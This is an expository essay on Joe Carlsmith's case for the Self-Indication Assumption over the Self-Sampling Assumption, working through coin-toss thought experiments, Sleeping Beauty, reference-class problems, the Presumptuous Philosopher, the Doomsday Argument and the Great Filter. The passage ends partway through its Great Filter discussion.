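# Joe Carlsmith's Case for the Self-Indication Assumption over the Self-Sampling Assumption

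## The two rules and the coin tosses that separate them

In anthropic reasoning, you draw conclusions about the world from the fact that you exist and from what you know about who and when you are. It bears on cosmology, where rival theories can imply different numbers of observers, and on forecasts of how long humanity will last. Two rules dominate the discussion. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) favors worlds that contain more observers with exactly your evidence. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) favors worlds in which those observers make up a larger fraction of some wider group, called the reference class.

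God's extreme coin toss is a thought experiment that shows how much SIA and SSA can disagree. You wake up alone in a white room and read a message on the wall saying that God tossed a fair coin and created one person in a room like this if it landed heads, or a million people in such rooms if it landed tails. Assuming the message is true, your confidence that the coin landed heads should be about one in a million on SIA and one half on SSA.

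The philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers SIA, and opens the case for it with this example because it is one of the worst for that rule. Carlsmith first made the argument in a series of four essays, ending with *SIA > SSA, part 4* (2021), and then revised it as the first chapter of an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority* (2022). Much of the vocabulary and many of the examples come from Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), though Bostrom sides with SSA. Carlsmith also draws on Katja Grace's honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), which applied SIA, SSA and a third principle to the question of how likely humanity is to die out. Carlsmith claims only to rank two prominent rules against each other, finds neither especially attractive in absolute terms, and leaves open that the true theory is something else.

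### Definitions and formulas

In Carlsmith's terms, an objective world is a complete description of how things are. A centered world adds a particular person and time, for example that you are the person in room 1 at noon. Your epistemic situation is all the evidence you have at a given moment, including apparent memories. Two people can share an epistemic situation, and so can one person at two different times if somebody wipes their memory in between. For that reason, we should strictly count observers at a time, or "observer-moments", although it is usually harmless to speak of people. Bostrom also came to count observer-moments, and eventually replaced SSA with a "Strong" version that applies to them. Carlsmith uses "SSA" to mean this version.

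Both rules start from a prior, which is the probability of each objective world before any anthropic adjustment. For a fair coin toss, the prior is 1/2 for each side, and in cosmology it comes from the ordinary scientific evidence. By default, Carlsmith assumes the prior already includes the fact that someone is in your epistemic situation. The two rules differ in how they then account for the fact that *you* are in it.

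Write pr(O) for the prior of an objective world O, n(O) for the number of observers in O who share your epistemic situation, and r(O) for the number of observers in O who belong to your reference class. The new probability p(O) is then:

SIA: p(O) = pr(O) × n(O), divided by the sum of pr × n over all the possible worlds.

SSA: p(O) = pr(O) × n(O)/r(O), divided by the sum of pr × n/r over all the possible worlds.

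The division only makes the probabilities add up to one, so odds are easier to work with. In the extreme coin toss, the prior odds of heads to tails are 1:1. SIA multiplies the heads side by 1 and the tails side by 1,000,000, so the probability of heads becomes 1 in 1,000,001. If SSA's reference class is the people God creates, everyone in it shares your evidence. The fraction is then 1/1 on heads and 1,000,000/1,000,000 on tails, so the odds stay at 1:1.

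After that, both rules divide the probability of each objective world equally among the observers you might be in that world. Carlsmith adapts this principle of indifference from the philosopher Adam Elga. If God has made ten exact copies of you in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and you cannot see your room's number, you should give each room a probability of 10%. The principle has critics, but SIA and SSA share it, so it doesn't favor either rule. Applied to the extreme coin toss, it makes you equally likely under SIA to be any of the 1,000,001 people God might have made. Under SSA, you are a million times likelier to be the lone person in the heads world than the occupant of any given room in the tails world.

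### Ten people either way

Carlsmith uses a case with a fixed number of people to explain why the prior should move from 1/2 even though the coin was fair. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in white rooms however it lands. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones. On tails, all ten get red jackets. You wake up and see that your jacket is red.

Here the rules agree, but for different reasons. Ten times as many people share your evidence on tails as on heads, so SIA moves the odds to 1:10. SSA uses the fraction of the reference class in red, which is 1/10 on heads and 10/10 on tails, so the odds are again 1:10. Both rules put heads at 1/11 and give you a 1/11 chance of being each of the eleven people in red who might exist.

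Someone who sees a red jacket but keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 gives a 50% chance to being the one red-jacketed person in the heads world, and 5% to being each of the ten people in the tails world. This person has ignored evidence. Before you look at your jacket, the probability of heads is 1/2. Your chance of having a red jacket is one in ten if the coin lands heads and 100% if it lands tails, so seeing red lowers the probability of heads to 1/11 by ordinary Bayesian updating (revising a probability by how well each hypothesis predicted what you saw). A blue jacket would have proved heads, and if one result of looking would raise your confidence, the other has to lower it. Before looking, you had a 45% chance of seeing blue and becoming certain of heads, and a 55% chance of seeing red and dropping to 1/11. The weighted average is the 1/2 you began with.

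This case also rules out the simplest reference class for SSA, which contains only the people who share your evidence. That choice would avoid any argument about who else belongs, but it makes n and r equal, so the fraction is 1 in every world that contains anyone like you. The rule could then never shift the odds between such worlds, and you would stay at 1/2 after seeing your red jacket. Bostrom also has a scientific reason for wanting a wider class. In a vast enough universe, for any observation, true or false, chance will produce a freak brain that makes it. To learn anything from an observation, you need to be able to prefer theories on which a large share of observers make it.

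SIA gets the jacket case right using only the people who share your evidence, because it depends on their number rather than on what fraction of a larger group they are. Carlsmith counts this strongly in its favor.

### One human and nine chimpanzees

Once SSA needs a wider reference class, its proponents have to specify how wide. In Carlsmith's next case, God again tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates one human in a white room and nine chimpanzees in the jungle. If it lands tails, he creates ten humans in white rooms. You find that you are a human in a white room.

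The chimpanzees make no difference under SIA. One observer has your evidence on heads and ten have it on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/11, as it was with the jackets. Under SSA, you first have to decide whether chimpanzees belong to the reference class. If they do, humans are 1/10 of the class on heads and all of it on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/11. If they don't, humans are the whole class either way, and the probability is 1/2. Your credence in heads therefore depends on whether you "could have been" a chimpanzee, in whatever sense the rule requires, even though you know you aren't one. The same question arises for ants, aliens and software copies of human brains, and Carlsmith's wider attack on reference classes starts with it.

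Carlsmith keeps his slightly awkward formulas so as not to rule out in advance the version of SSA that leaves out the chimpanzees and gives 1/2. A neater formulation would treat the whole dispute as being about one piece of evidence, "I exist", which SIA considers likelier in worlds with more observers and SSA does not. But if every creature here counts as an observer, both outcomes contain ten, so "I exist" favors neither. Both rules then arrive at 1/11 on learning "I am human", which leaves out the version of SSA that gives 1/2.

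### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known puzzle in this area involves different moments in one person's life rather than different people. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, alter her memory so that she cannot tell the second awakening from the first, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

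Heads contains one observer-moment with her evidence and tails contains two, so SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3 (the "thirder" answer). SSA, with the awakenings in the experiment as the reference class, gives 1/2 (the "halfer" answer). *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption*, a later blog post defending SIA, traces the disagreement to whether the relative probability of being one person-at-a-time rather than another depends on who else exists. On SIA it does not, so Monday-after-heads and Monday-after-tails remain equally probable despite the extra Tuesday awakening after tails. A halfer who uses SSA gives Monday-after-heads 1/2 but Monday-after-tails only 1/4, because the two tails awakenings split the 1/2 probability of tails.

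Carlsmith shows with a small calculation that each rule gives the same answer whether or not the awakenings, or the people in white rooms, are perfect duplicates. Suppose heads creates one person and tails two, and a further fair coin for each person decides whether that person has evidence A or evidence B. You have A. Four worlds contain someone with A: heads with A, and tails with AA, AB or BA. Their prior odds are 2:1:1:1. SIA multiplies these by the number of people with A, to get 2:2:1:1, so the probability of heads is 2/6, or 1/3. SSA multiplies by the fraction of people with A, to get 2 : 1 : 1/2 : 1/2, so the probability of heads is 2/4, or 1/2. Someone who made no anthropic adjustment would stop at the prior odds and answer 2/5, which changes as more kinds of evidence become possible.

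### SIA without the reference class

The older literature uses the term SIA differently. *Self-Indication Assumption*, an online reference entry, notes that Bostrom used the name for an extra premise added to SSA, while most people now use it for the two together. The entry traces the idea to Dennis Dieks, who proposed it in 1992 as a rebuttal to the Doomsday Argument, the argument that humanity will probably end fairly soon because otherwise we would be unusually early among all humans.

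In the additive form, you first multiply each world's prior by r, on the grounds that you are likelier to exist if your reference class has more members. You then apply SSA, which multiplies the result by n/r, so r cancels and n remains. If the reference class includes the chimpanzees, the first step multiplies both heads and tails by 10, which leaves the odds unchanged, and the second step takes the odds to 1:10. If the class excludes them, the first step already takes the odds to 1:10 and the second doesn't change them, so the probability of heads is 1/11 in both cases.

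Carlsmith accepts that this procedure always gives the same results as plain SIA, but rejects it as an account of what SIA is because it concedes too much to SSA. For Carlsmith, the attraction of SIA is that you never need a reference class, which is better than being free to pick any class you like. The additive form also makes SIA look like a large correction that happens to undo another large correction, when in Doomsday-like cases plain SIA makes no correction. This argument is about explanation, so someone who cares only about the final probabilities can ignore it. But it does affect how plausible SIA looks, because a premise added to cancel an unwelcome conclusion is more suspicious than a rule that never leads to that conclusion.

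SIA favors worlds with more people "who you could be", as *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's blog summary of the honours thesis, puts it. The additive form also encourages the misreading that SIA favors worlds with many observers of any kind. If you can see that your jacket is red, SIA doesn't favor a theory for adding a million people in blue jackets. If the lights are off and you can't see your jacket, those million count, because you could be one of them.

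### The pictures behind the rules

Carlsmith admits that neither rule has a satisfying story to explain why anyone should follow it. In the story for SIA, God reaches into a hat of possible people, all in your epistemic situation, and draws out some number of them to be real. You were in the hat and might not have been drawn. Since you were, there were probably many draws. The story works best if the hat holds a very large but finite number of people, because with infinitely many, it is unclear what your chance of being drawn would mean. It also relies on a good deal of dubious metaphysics about people who do not exist.

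In the story for SSA, God makes sure to include you in any world where someone will have your evidence, however many such people there are, and then puts you at random into one of the places in the reference class. So you can be surprised to be human rather than chimpanzee, but not to exist. Bostrom insists that SSA posits no mechanism for scattering souls and is only a way of assigning probabilities. Carlsmith replies by asking why probabilities assigned in that way should match the truth if nothing in the world corresponds to them, a question Bostrom leaves unanswered. The question is fair, but SIA's defenders need to answer it too, because the hat in their story is no more real than the scattering.

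Carlsmith gives a less fanciful picture of SIA, which he credits to a suggestion of Grace's. You know your epistemic situation and ask which of the people who might be in it is you. You have no reason to favor one over another, so you weight each only by the probability that they exist. In Sleeping Beauty there are three candidates, Monday-after-heads, Monday-after-tails and Tuesday-after-tails. Each has a 50% chance of existing, so each gets 1/3. If the coin had only a 25% chance of heads, the weights would be 1:3:3 and heads would get 1/7, as the SIA formula requires.

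But it seems this reasoning can be repeated. Once Beauty thinks tails has probability 2/3, each of the two tails awakenings is twice as likely to exist as the heads one. Weights of 1:2:2 put heads at 1/5. Tails is now at 4/5, so the weights become 1:4:4 and heads falls to 1/9. Each round lowers it further, and Beauty ends up certain of tails even though the coin is fair. One can stipulate that the weighting happens only once, but Carlsmith does not see what in the picture justifies this, so he mostly stays with the hat. A defender of the picture could answer that the weights should be the probabilities of existing *before* Beauty takes her awakening into account, since the 2/3 already includes that evidence and a second round would count it twice. This keeps Beauty from becoming certain of tails, but the idea comes from ordinary Bayesian practice, not from the principle of indifference that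 made the picture appealing.

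## What SSA implies about unflipped coins, boulders and reference classes

In the extreme coin toss, you should be almost certain of tails on SIA and at 1/2 on SSA. Adding colored jackets can reverse which view makes you almost certain of an outcome. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, God creates one person in a red jacket, and if it lands tails, he creates one person in red and a million in blue. While the lights are off and you can't see your jacket, the odds of heads to tails are 1:1,000,001 on SIA and 1:1 on SSA. Then the lights come on and you see that your jacket is red. Each outcome contains exactly one person with that evidence, so on SIA your credence in heads becomes 1/2. On SSA, with people as the reference class, your chance of having a red jacket was 1 if heads and 1 in 1,000,001 if tails, so you become almost certain of heads.

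Each rule therefore gives an extreme answer at one of the two stages. Carlsmith argues that SSA's extreme answers are worse because they apply to coins nobody has tossed yet.

### A coin God has not yet tossed

In Carlsmith's "red-jacketed high-roller" case, adapted from Bostrom, you wake up in a red jacket and God tells you that he has created nobody else so far. He is about to toss a fair coin, and he will create a million people in blue jackets if it lands tails, but nobody more if it lands heads. Carlsmith assigns the million people to heads but then reasons as though they came with tails, so the version here uses tails.

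On SIA, the probability of heads stays at 1/2, because one person has your evidence whichever way the coin lands. On SSA, the reference class includes people who don't exist yet, so you are its only member if the coin lands heads and one of 1,000,001 if it lands tails. The odds of heads therefore go from 1:1 to 1,000,001:1, and on SSA you should be about 99.9999% sure that a fair coin will land heads before God tosses it.

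Sleeping Beauty contains a mild version of this. The experimenters need the coin only to decide whether to wake Beauty on Tuesday, so they can toss it on Monday night. Suppose they do, and they tell her on Monday what day it is. A halfer who gave 1/2 to Monday-after-heads and 1/4 to Monday-after-tails now rules out Tuesday and arrives at 2/3 for heads. A thirder, who gave each of them 1/3, arrives at 1/2.

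A defender of SSA can point out that SIA also gives a fair coin a credence other than 1/2 when the lights are off, and Carlsmith grants that philosophers disagree about when beliefs must match known chances. But in the dark, the toss has already helped determine who exists, perhaps including you, whereas the high-roller exists before the toss and will have existed whichever way it lands.

Some philosophers accept such results. Bostrom names John Leslie as one of them in *Observation Selection Theory*, the tenth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. Leslie has also suggested that the reasoning works smoothly only where the future is more or less fixed, so it might not apply to a truly random coin. Bostrom doesn't think determinism matters here.

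### Saving the puppy

In Carlsmith's next case, you wake up in a red jacket and see a boulder rolling toward a puppy that you can't reach. No other people exist, but a button beside you would create a trillion people, all in blue jackets. You resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves. Suppose that, based on the physics, the boulder has a one-in-a-million chance of swerving.

The prior odds of a swerve are 1:999,999, and SIA leaves them unchanged because one person has your evidence in either case. On SSA, you are the whole reference class if the boulder swerves and about a trillionth of it if not. Dividing the 999,999 by a trillion gives odds of roughly a million to one in favor of a swerve. Before making the resolution, you expected the puppy to die, and now you are almost certain that it will live.

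Nobody in this debate thinks the resolution pushes the boulder. Carlsmith calls the effect "evidential telekinesis", and Bostrom also denies that SSA gives any reason to believe in paranormal causation. You would pay for access to the button if you followed evidential decision theory, which chooses whichever act would be the best news, but not if you followed causal decision theory, which considers only what an act brings about. On either theory, you would expect the boulder to swerve once you had made the resolution.

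This case is modeled on Bostrom's story of Lazy Adam, which Matthew Adelstein quotes in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024). Adam and Eve, the only two people, know that having a child would lead to billions of descendants. They resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, and Adam rests, expecting the deer to come. Bostrom defended Adam's expectation by saying that sound probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual circumstances. Adelstein replies that the objection is that Adam shouldn't be so confident, not that he will turn out to be wrong.

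Milan Ćirković offers a subtler defense, which Adelstein also discusses. He argues that if SSA is right, you should expect the set-up to fail in some more ordinary way. If there is one chance in a thousand that the button doesn't work, a broken button is a thousand times likelier than a swerve, and it would also keep the trillion people from existing. On SSA you would then expect the button to fail and the puppy to die, and the chance of a swerve would rise only to about one in a thousand. This makes the boulder's swerve unlikely again, but you are now 99.9% sure that a button you thought 99.9% reliable is broken, only because a working one would create people. Adelstein also gives a case without such ordinary alternatives, in which a device will destroy the world if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47. If the world otherwise faces few threats and has an enormous future, SSA implies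 that you should expect the number to be 47.

### The same trick with copies of yourself

SIA favors worlds with more people in your epistemic situation, so to try to exploit it, you have to create people in that situation. In Carlsmith's version, you set up a machine that will make a trillion copies of you if and only if the boulder swerves. Each copy would have your memories and be in a sealed white room. You then prepare to enter a sealed white room yourself.

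Before you enter the room, there is one observer-moment with your evidence whether or not the boulder swerves, so the chance of a swerve is still one in a million. Once you are inside, a trillion and one people share your evidence if the boulder swerved, and only you do if it didn't, so the odds that it swerved become about a million to one. You can foresee this from outside the room, so you know you will soon be nearly certain of something you now consider almost impossible.

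Carlsmith compares the person in the room to the number 672, drawn from a bucket of numbers from 1 to 1,000. If 672 could think, it would reasonably conclude that there had been many draws, though it would be wrong if there had been only one. You might try to protect yourself by leaving a note in the room saying that the puppy is dead. That makes sense if you care only about your original self. But if the boulder does swerve, the note misleads a trillion copies, so in expectation it corrects about one belief and makes about a million false.

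The false confidence can also end when someone leaves the room. If someone kills all but one of the occupants before opening the doors, the survivor who walks out should expect a dead puppy, because there is again one observer-moment with that evidence either way. Similarly, Beauty's credence returns to 1/2 on Wednesday, when the experiment is over.

Carlsmith admits that this result is uncomfortable for SIA, but he considers it less bad because on SIA you never expect the trick to work when you are deciding whether to try it. On SSA, you can start celebrating as soon as you have made your resolution. The difference is real, but a rule that lets you predict your own mistaken certainty is still odd.

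### Which people belong in the class

The high-roller and the puppy are problems for SSA only if the people in blue belong to your reference class. Leaving them out requires a reason, and Carlsmith can't find any fact about the world that would make one class correct and another incorrect. SSA doesn't rule out a class made up of you, Winston Churchill, the 47 pigs that acted in the film *Babe* and a few distant aliens. The obvious objection is that this class is arbitrary, so Carlsmith looks for a non-arbitrary one.

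The minimal class, which contains only people with exactly your evidence, is a natural candidate because it keeps the high-roller at 1/2 and the boulder on course. But it also keeps you at 1/2 after you see your red jacket, as we saw in the case with ten people either way. Carlsmith names Joseph Halpern, Christopher Meacham and Radford Neal as authors whose views give that answer. Tristan Cook defends the minimal class in *Anthropics*, a forum comment, arguing that it leads to good decisions. If you pair it with a decision theory on which you choose for all your copies at once, you act as you would have wanted to before the experiment began. In the jacket case, you would stay at 1/2 but count a bet on tails ten times over, since ten people would be making it. Cook adds that no standard decision theory does the same for SSA with a wider class. This defense answers the objection only for someone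 who thinks that anthropic probabilities exist to guide choices, but Carlsmith wants to know how the coin landed. Cook would prefer to do without anthropic probabilities altogether.

The maximal reference class, at the other extreme, contains all observer-moments. Carlsmith considers it the best option for a supporter of SSA, but it brings back the problems with the high-roller and the puppy in full. Its boundary is also less natural than it looks, because the class is meant to include things you know you are not, which leaves no clear reason to exclude rocks, electrons or the number seven. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Brian Tomasik objects that "observer" has no sharp definition, because consciousness is not all-or-nothing. That is a problem for SIA too, since it also requires counting observers, although only those who share your evidence.

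Between the extremes, you could choose humans, but primates or creatures of roughly human intelligence seem no worse. You could justify a boundary by saying that your class contains whatever you could have been, given your essential nature. Carlsmith replies that forecasts about the universe would then depend on whether you could have been a computer emulation of a brain. Adelstein adds that what could have been true is the wrong kind of possibility, because someone who thinks that everything happens by necessity should still suspect cheating when an opponent gets ten royal flushes in a row.

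Bostrom replies that people may reasonably choose different reference classes, just as they may reasonably start from different priors. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of the book, he argues that the respectable uses of anthropic reasoning work with almost any sensible reference class. For example, you can conclude that you are not a freak brain formed by chance using a class only slightly wider than the minimal one. But the Doomsday Argument needs a class that includes far-future beings who may think very differently from us, so a reasonable person can reject it.

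Carlsmith concedes that the comparison with priors makes reference classes less objectionable. But they add a second subjective choice, so two people with the same priors and evidence could disagree forever. It is also harder to say what a reference class represents than what a prior does. Bostrom himself ends by listing the reference class among the problems that remain mysterious.

The comparison with priors also helps less with the high-roller case than with the Doomsday Argument. The million extra people might differ from you only in the color of their jackets. Bostrom allows in a footnote that doomsday reasoning is more persuasive against large numbers of future people in states very similar to ours, so he needs some other reason to exclude the people in blue jackets from the reference class.

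### Changing the class when the lights come on

Bostrom's solution is to let the reference class change with your evidence. In the earlier example, a coin toss creates one person in a red jacket on heads, and one in red plus a million in blue on tails. While the lights are off, your reference class is the people in the dark. Once the lights are on, it is the people who know they are wearing red. Everyone in each class shares your evidence, so the fraction of the class with your evidence is always 1, and you can assign heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after seeing your jacket.

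The two answers conflict. In the dark, you would say that *if* your jacket is red, the odds of heads are about a million to one. Then you learn that it is red, but your credence in heads stays at 1/2. In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom explains that you have lost information as well as gained it. You no longer know "I am now in the dark", so you are not bound by what you would have concluded from that position. Carlsmith answers that people constantly lose this kind of information. When a clock moves from 7:00 to 7:01, you stop knowing that it is 7:00, and nobody thinks this frees you from ordinary updating.

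Carlsmith's other objection is that the method fails by Bostrom's own standards. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates a million people however it lands. On heads they all get red jackets, and on tails one gets a red jacket and the rest get blue. You see that your jacket is red. Heads should now be a million times likelier than tails. But if your reference class is the people who know they are wearing red, everyone in it has the same evidence as you either way, so you stay at 1/2.

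Bostrom's text largely bears this out. He uses beards instead of jackets. Heads produces one man with a black beard and one with a white beard, and tails produces only the man with the black beard. Each man spends one hour in the dark and one in the light. If the reference class includes every observer-moment, a man who sees that his beard is black should assign heads a probability of 1/3. Bostrom gets 1/2 by placing that man in a class of his own. A few pages later, he discusses a case with three rooms. One theory puts black beards in two of them and a white beard in the third, and the other reverses the numbers. Bostrom says that if you have a black beard, you should assign the first theory a probability of 2/3, and that the minimal class is wrong because it gives 1/2. He gets 2/3 by putting black and white beards in the same class.

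In the chapter, Bostrom is more guarded than Carlsmith's account suggests. He says only that changing the class is permissible, and that anyone willing to accept the strange results may keep the universal class. He also suggests that the two cases might differ because your class should perhaps contain those who are applying the same rule as you. Everyone in the three rooms is still unsure which theory is true, but the man with the white beard in the coin case knows that the coin landed heads, so he has nothing left to work out and might not belong in your class.

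This would separate Bostrom's two cases, but it causes a problem in Carlsmith's. Anyone in blue there also knows how the coin landed, so the idea would support 1/2. Suppose God also gives one of the million people a blue jacket if the coin lands heads. The people in blue are no longer quite certain how it landed, so they rejoin your reference class, and your confidence in heads rises from 1/2 to 99.9999% because one person in a million changed jackets. Bostrom offers the idea only as worth exploring, and concedes that it is hard to say when two people are following the same rule.

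### Killing people and never creating them

Even with a fixed reference class, SSA makes your answer depend on people you know you are not. Carlsmith illustrates this with two cases adapted from Stuart Armstrong. In the first, God creates ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue, and tosses a fair coin. After an hour, he kills the nine in blue if the coin landed heads, or the one in red if it landed tails. Then he rings a bell, and you hear it. In the second, God creates only the person in red if the coin lands heads, and only the nine in blue if it lands tails.

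When you wonder about your jacket, both stories leave one person in red on heads or nine in blue on tails. SIA gives odds of 1:9, and so a 10% chance of heads, in both. SSA's answer depends on the history. If God creates all ten people and then kills some, you start with a 10% chance of wearing red. Wearers of either color had a 50% chance of surviving, so you learn nothing from the bell and stay at 10%. (A strict count of observer-moments changes this somewhat, because the survivors' later moments enlarge the reference class. If they spend another hour in the dark, the answer is about 16%.) If God never creates the others, the answer is 50%, because everyone in the reference class shares your evidence.

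Cian Dorr makes the same kind of argument about Sleeping Beauty, and Frank Arntzenius has a related series of cases. Suppose the experimenters wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but on Tuesday after heads they ring a bell an hour after she wakes. During the first hour, she should give 1/4 to each of the four combinations of day and coin. If no bell rings, she rules out Tuesday after heads and should give 1/3 to each of the remaining three. A halfer has to say that her credence in heads should be 1/2 if the experimenters instead let her sleep through Tuesday after heads, even though in both versions she knows that she isn't in that situation.

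Bostrom accepts this dependence on outsiders and tries to present it as a strength. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, he argues that the Sleeping Beauty problem has no single answer until we specify who else exists and what Beauty's reference class is. If the class contains only the awakenings she can't tell apart, heads gets 1/2. If Beauty is the only observer and the class includes all her observer-moments, those awakenings are one of three observer-moments on heads and two of four on tails, so heads gets 2/5. As the number of outsiders in the class grows, the answer approaches 1/3.

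This explains why both answers attract people, and it lets a supporter of SSA agree with SIA in a crowded world. But it doesn't explain why outsiders should matter. Carlsmith finds no relevant difference between the dead and the never created, and considers the argument strong support for SIA. Armstrong later changed his view for reasons to do with decision theory.

### Alice, Bob and the solipsist

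Suppose God kills 99 of 100 people in the dark if a coin lands heads, and only one if it lands tails. Those who survive to hear the bell should put heads at 1%, even though they couldn't have observed their own deaths. A defender of SSA might say that nonexistence is special because you could never have observed it, but the same is true of death in this case.

Carlsmith's original essays contain a further argument, which the thesis leaves out. God flips a coin, creating one person if it lands heads and a million if it lands tails, and it lands tails. Bob, one of the million, reasons that he would have existed either way, so he keeps his credence in tails at 1/2. Alice, in the next room, reasons the same way. But heads would have produced only one person, so at least one of them is wrong about existing either way. Perhaps both are, since God might have created Cheryl instead.

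The best defense of SSA is that Bob knows he exists, so whichever possible world is actual contains him. He makes no claim about what would have happened. Carlsmith takes this reply seriously and doesn't regard the argument about Alice as decisive. The reply is coherent, but the same reasoning may also exclude evidence that SSA accepts. If Bob can see that he is wearing a red jacket, then the actual world contains him in a red jacket, yet SSA still requires him to treat the color as evidence. He would have to add that existing is different because without it he could have no evidence at all.

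SSA also favors solipsism, the view that you are the only observer. Suppose you give solipsism a prior of one in a billion, and that if it is false, your reference class contains 100 billion people. SSA then multiplies the odds of solipsism by 100 billion, and you end up about 99% sure of it. If the class contains observer-moments, theories on which you have a past and future also lose probability, so you should doubt your memories and expect not to last. A low enough prior would block the conclusion, and so would the minimal class. Carlsmith isn't sure this objection adds much to the others, but it is strongest against SSA with the maximal class, the version Carlsmith finds least arbitrary.

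## The Presumptuous Philosopher, the Doomsday Argument and the Great Filter

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher, which resembles the extreme coin toss but concerns physics. In the year 2100, physicists have only two candidates left for a theory of everything. Both imply a finite universe, but T1 implies 10^24 observers (a trillion trillion) and T2 implies 10^36. The other evidence favors neither theory, so the physicists prepare a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because T2 is already a trillion times more likely to be true.

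The philosopher would continue to favor T2 despite considerable evidence against it. If early results favored T1 by a thousand to one, SIA would still imply odds of a billion to one for T2. If T2 were true, about one observer in a thousand would see results that misleading, which is 10^33 observers, a billion times as many as T1 contains. Carlsmith describes a version in which the philosopher bets against the physicists at this point and loses. When the evidence for T1 reaches a million to one, the philosopher mortgages a house to bet again and loses that bet too. Leslie, Ćirković, Bostrom, Arntzenius and Dorr treat the case as more or less decisive against SIA.

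Carlsmith agrees that the result is very bad, but with qualifications. One is that the extra observers must be people you might be, like the people in blue jackets while the lights were off. The problem remains, because knowing that you live on Earth doesn't tell you where Earth is, and a larger universe may contain more planets that look just like it to their inhabitants.

Nobody should be certain of SIA. If you gave SIA 90% and SSA 10%, and averaged their answers using those weights, you would still give T1 about 10% once the physicists' evidence favored it. Adelstein thinks much of the case's force comes from people overlooking this. But being 90% confident that the physicists are wrong, only because of the number of observers, still seems presumptuous.

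Carlsmith also objects to the story of the lost bets, because it assumes that SIA is false. If SIA is right, a philosopher in this position will almost always win. The story is like one in which somebody bets that Bob won't win the lottery and loses twice in a row. This is a fair objection to the ending, but a critic can leave the ending out and object only to the philosopher's confidence before the experiment.

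### When SSA contradicts the scientists

Carlsmith's more important reply is that SSA leads to the same behavior. Suppose Earth sits at the exact center of a giant sphere of space that is larger on T2 than on T1, and everyone who lives elsewhere can tell that they are not at the center. Both theories imply the same number of people in your situation, so on SIA you wait for the experiment. On SSA, with all observers in the reference class, you are a far smaller fraction of the class on T2, so if the totals are again 10^24 and 10^36, you should tell the physicists that T1 is a trillion times more likely.

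Olle Häggström, in *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022), gets the same result with time instead of space. In his thought experiment, humanity has established that it is alone in the universe and has ended all risk of early extinction, so it will last as long as the universe does. Physicists give even odds to T1, which implies a long future with 10^24 observers in total, and T2, which implies a much longer one with 10^36. The believer in SSA announces that T1 is a trillion times more likely than T2. Häggström's philosopher and Bostrom's would each keep the physicists' even odds in the other's case.

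Adelstein imagines that archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric humans once lived, all similar enough to us to belong in our reference class. On SSA, a philosopher should reject this evidence, because we would be unlikely to live so late if that many people had lived before us. This philosopher is contradicting evidence that the archaeologists already have, rather than predicting the result of an experiment.

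These cases show that both rules can be presumptuous, so they give no reason to prefer SSA.

### The Doomsday Argument

Häggström's case has the same structure as the Doomsday Argument, which people usually credit to the physicist Brandon Carter. In Carlsmith's version, humanity will either die out after about 200 billion people have lived or last until 200 trillion have. You give early extinction a probability of 10% and the longer future 90%, based on ordinary evidence about nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

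With all humans as the reference class, SSA favors early extinction. The same number of people have your evidence in both futures, but their share of the class is a thousand times larger if extinction comes early. The odds of early extinction therefore go from 10:90 to 10,000:90, which raises its probability to about 99%. On SIA it stays at 10%, because only the number of people with your evidence matters. If you didn't know when you lived, SIA would favor the longer future by an extra factor of a thousand, but learning that you are among the first 200 billion people would cancel this.

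*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* argues that the usual presentation is more extreme than Carter's own reasoning. On its reading of Carter, your early birth is evidence about what proportion of civilizations like ours die early, and it bears on our own fate only through that proportion. Suppose you start with a 50% probability that humanity will die early. The usual calculation raises this to 99.9%. If you instead consider every proportion from 0% to 100% equally likely, it rises to about 86%. If you already know that exactly half of such civilizations die early, it stays at 50%.

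The result also depends on the reference class. If the extra people in the longer future would all be software emulations of brains, and you leave emulations out of the class, the probability of early extinction stays at 10%. Carlsmith considers it ad hoc to choose a class to get this result. Adelstein adds that you would still have to expect few future people *like us*, either because humanity dies out or because it turns into something else.

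The result also depends on how many non-human observers are in the reference class. Suppose the class also contains 200 trillion aliens, whatever happens to us. It then has about 200 trillion members if we die out early and 400 trillion if we don't, so the probability of early extinction rises only to 18%. With 200 quadrillion aliens, it would stay at about 10%. SSA is therefore less pessimistic if there are many aliens, but it also makes your estimate of the danger from pandemics depend on how many aliens live in places we will never reach.

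The same outsiders can lead to the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion under SSA. Suppose T1 and T2 each also include far more than 10^36 observers whom you know you are not. People in your situation are then a tiny fraction of the reference class on either theory, but that fraction is a trillion times larger on T2, so Carlsmith concludes that SSA also favors T2.

### A filter ahead of us

SIA avoids the Doomsday Argument, but it may lead to a different doomsday argument. We see no sign of other civilizations, so something must make it very rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilization that spreads visibly through space. Robin Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. The filter could be behind us, if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if most civilizations destroy themselves or never spread. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argues that SIA favors a filter ahead of us, because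 if the early steps are easy, more civilizations reach our stage and more people are in our situation.

For example, suppose that either 10 civilizations reach our stage and 1 in 10 spreads through space, or 10,000 reach it and 1 in 10,000 spreads. On average, one civilization spreads in each case, so the sky looks equally empty. With equal priors, our chance of spreading is the average of 10% and 0.01%, or about 5%. If all the civilizations have similar populations and we can't tell which is ours, SIA favors the second case by 1,000 to 1, which lowers our chance of spreading to about 0.02%.

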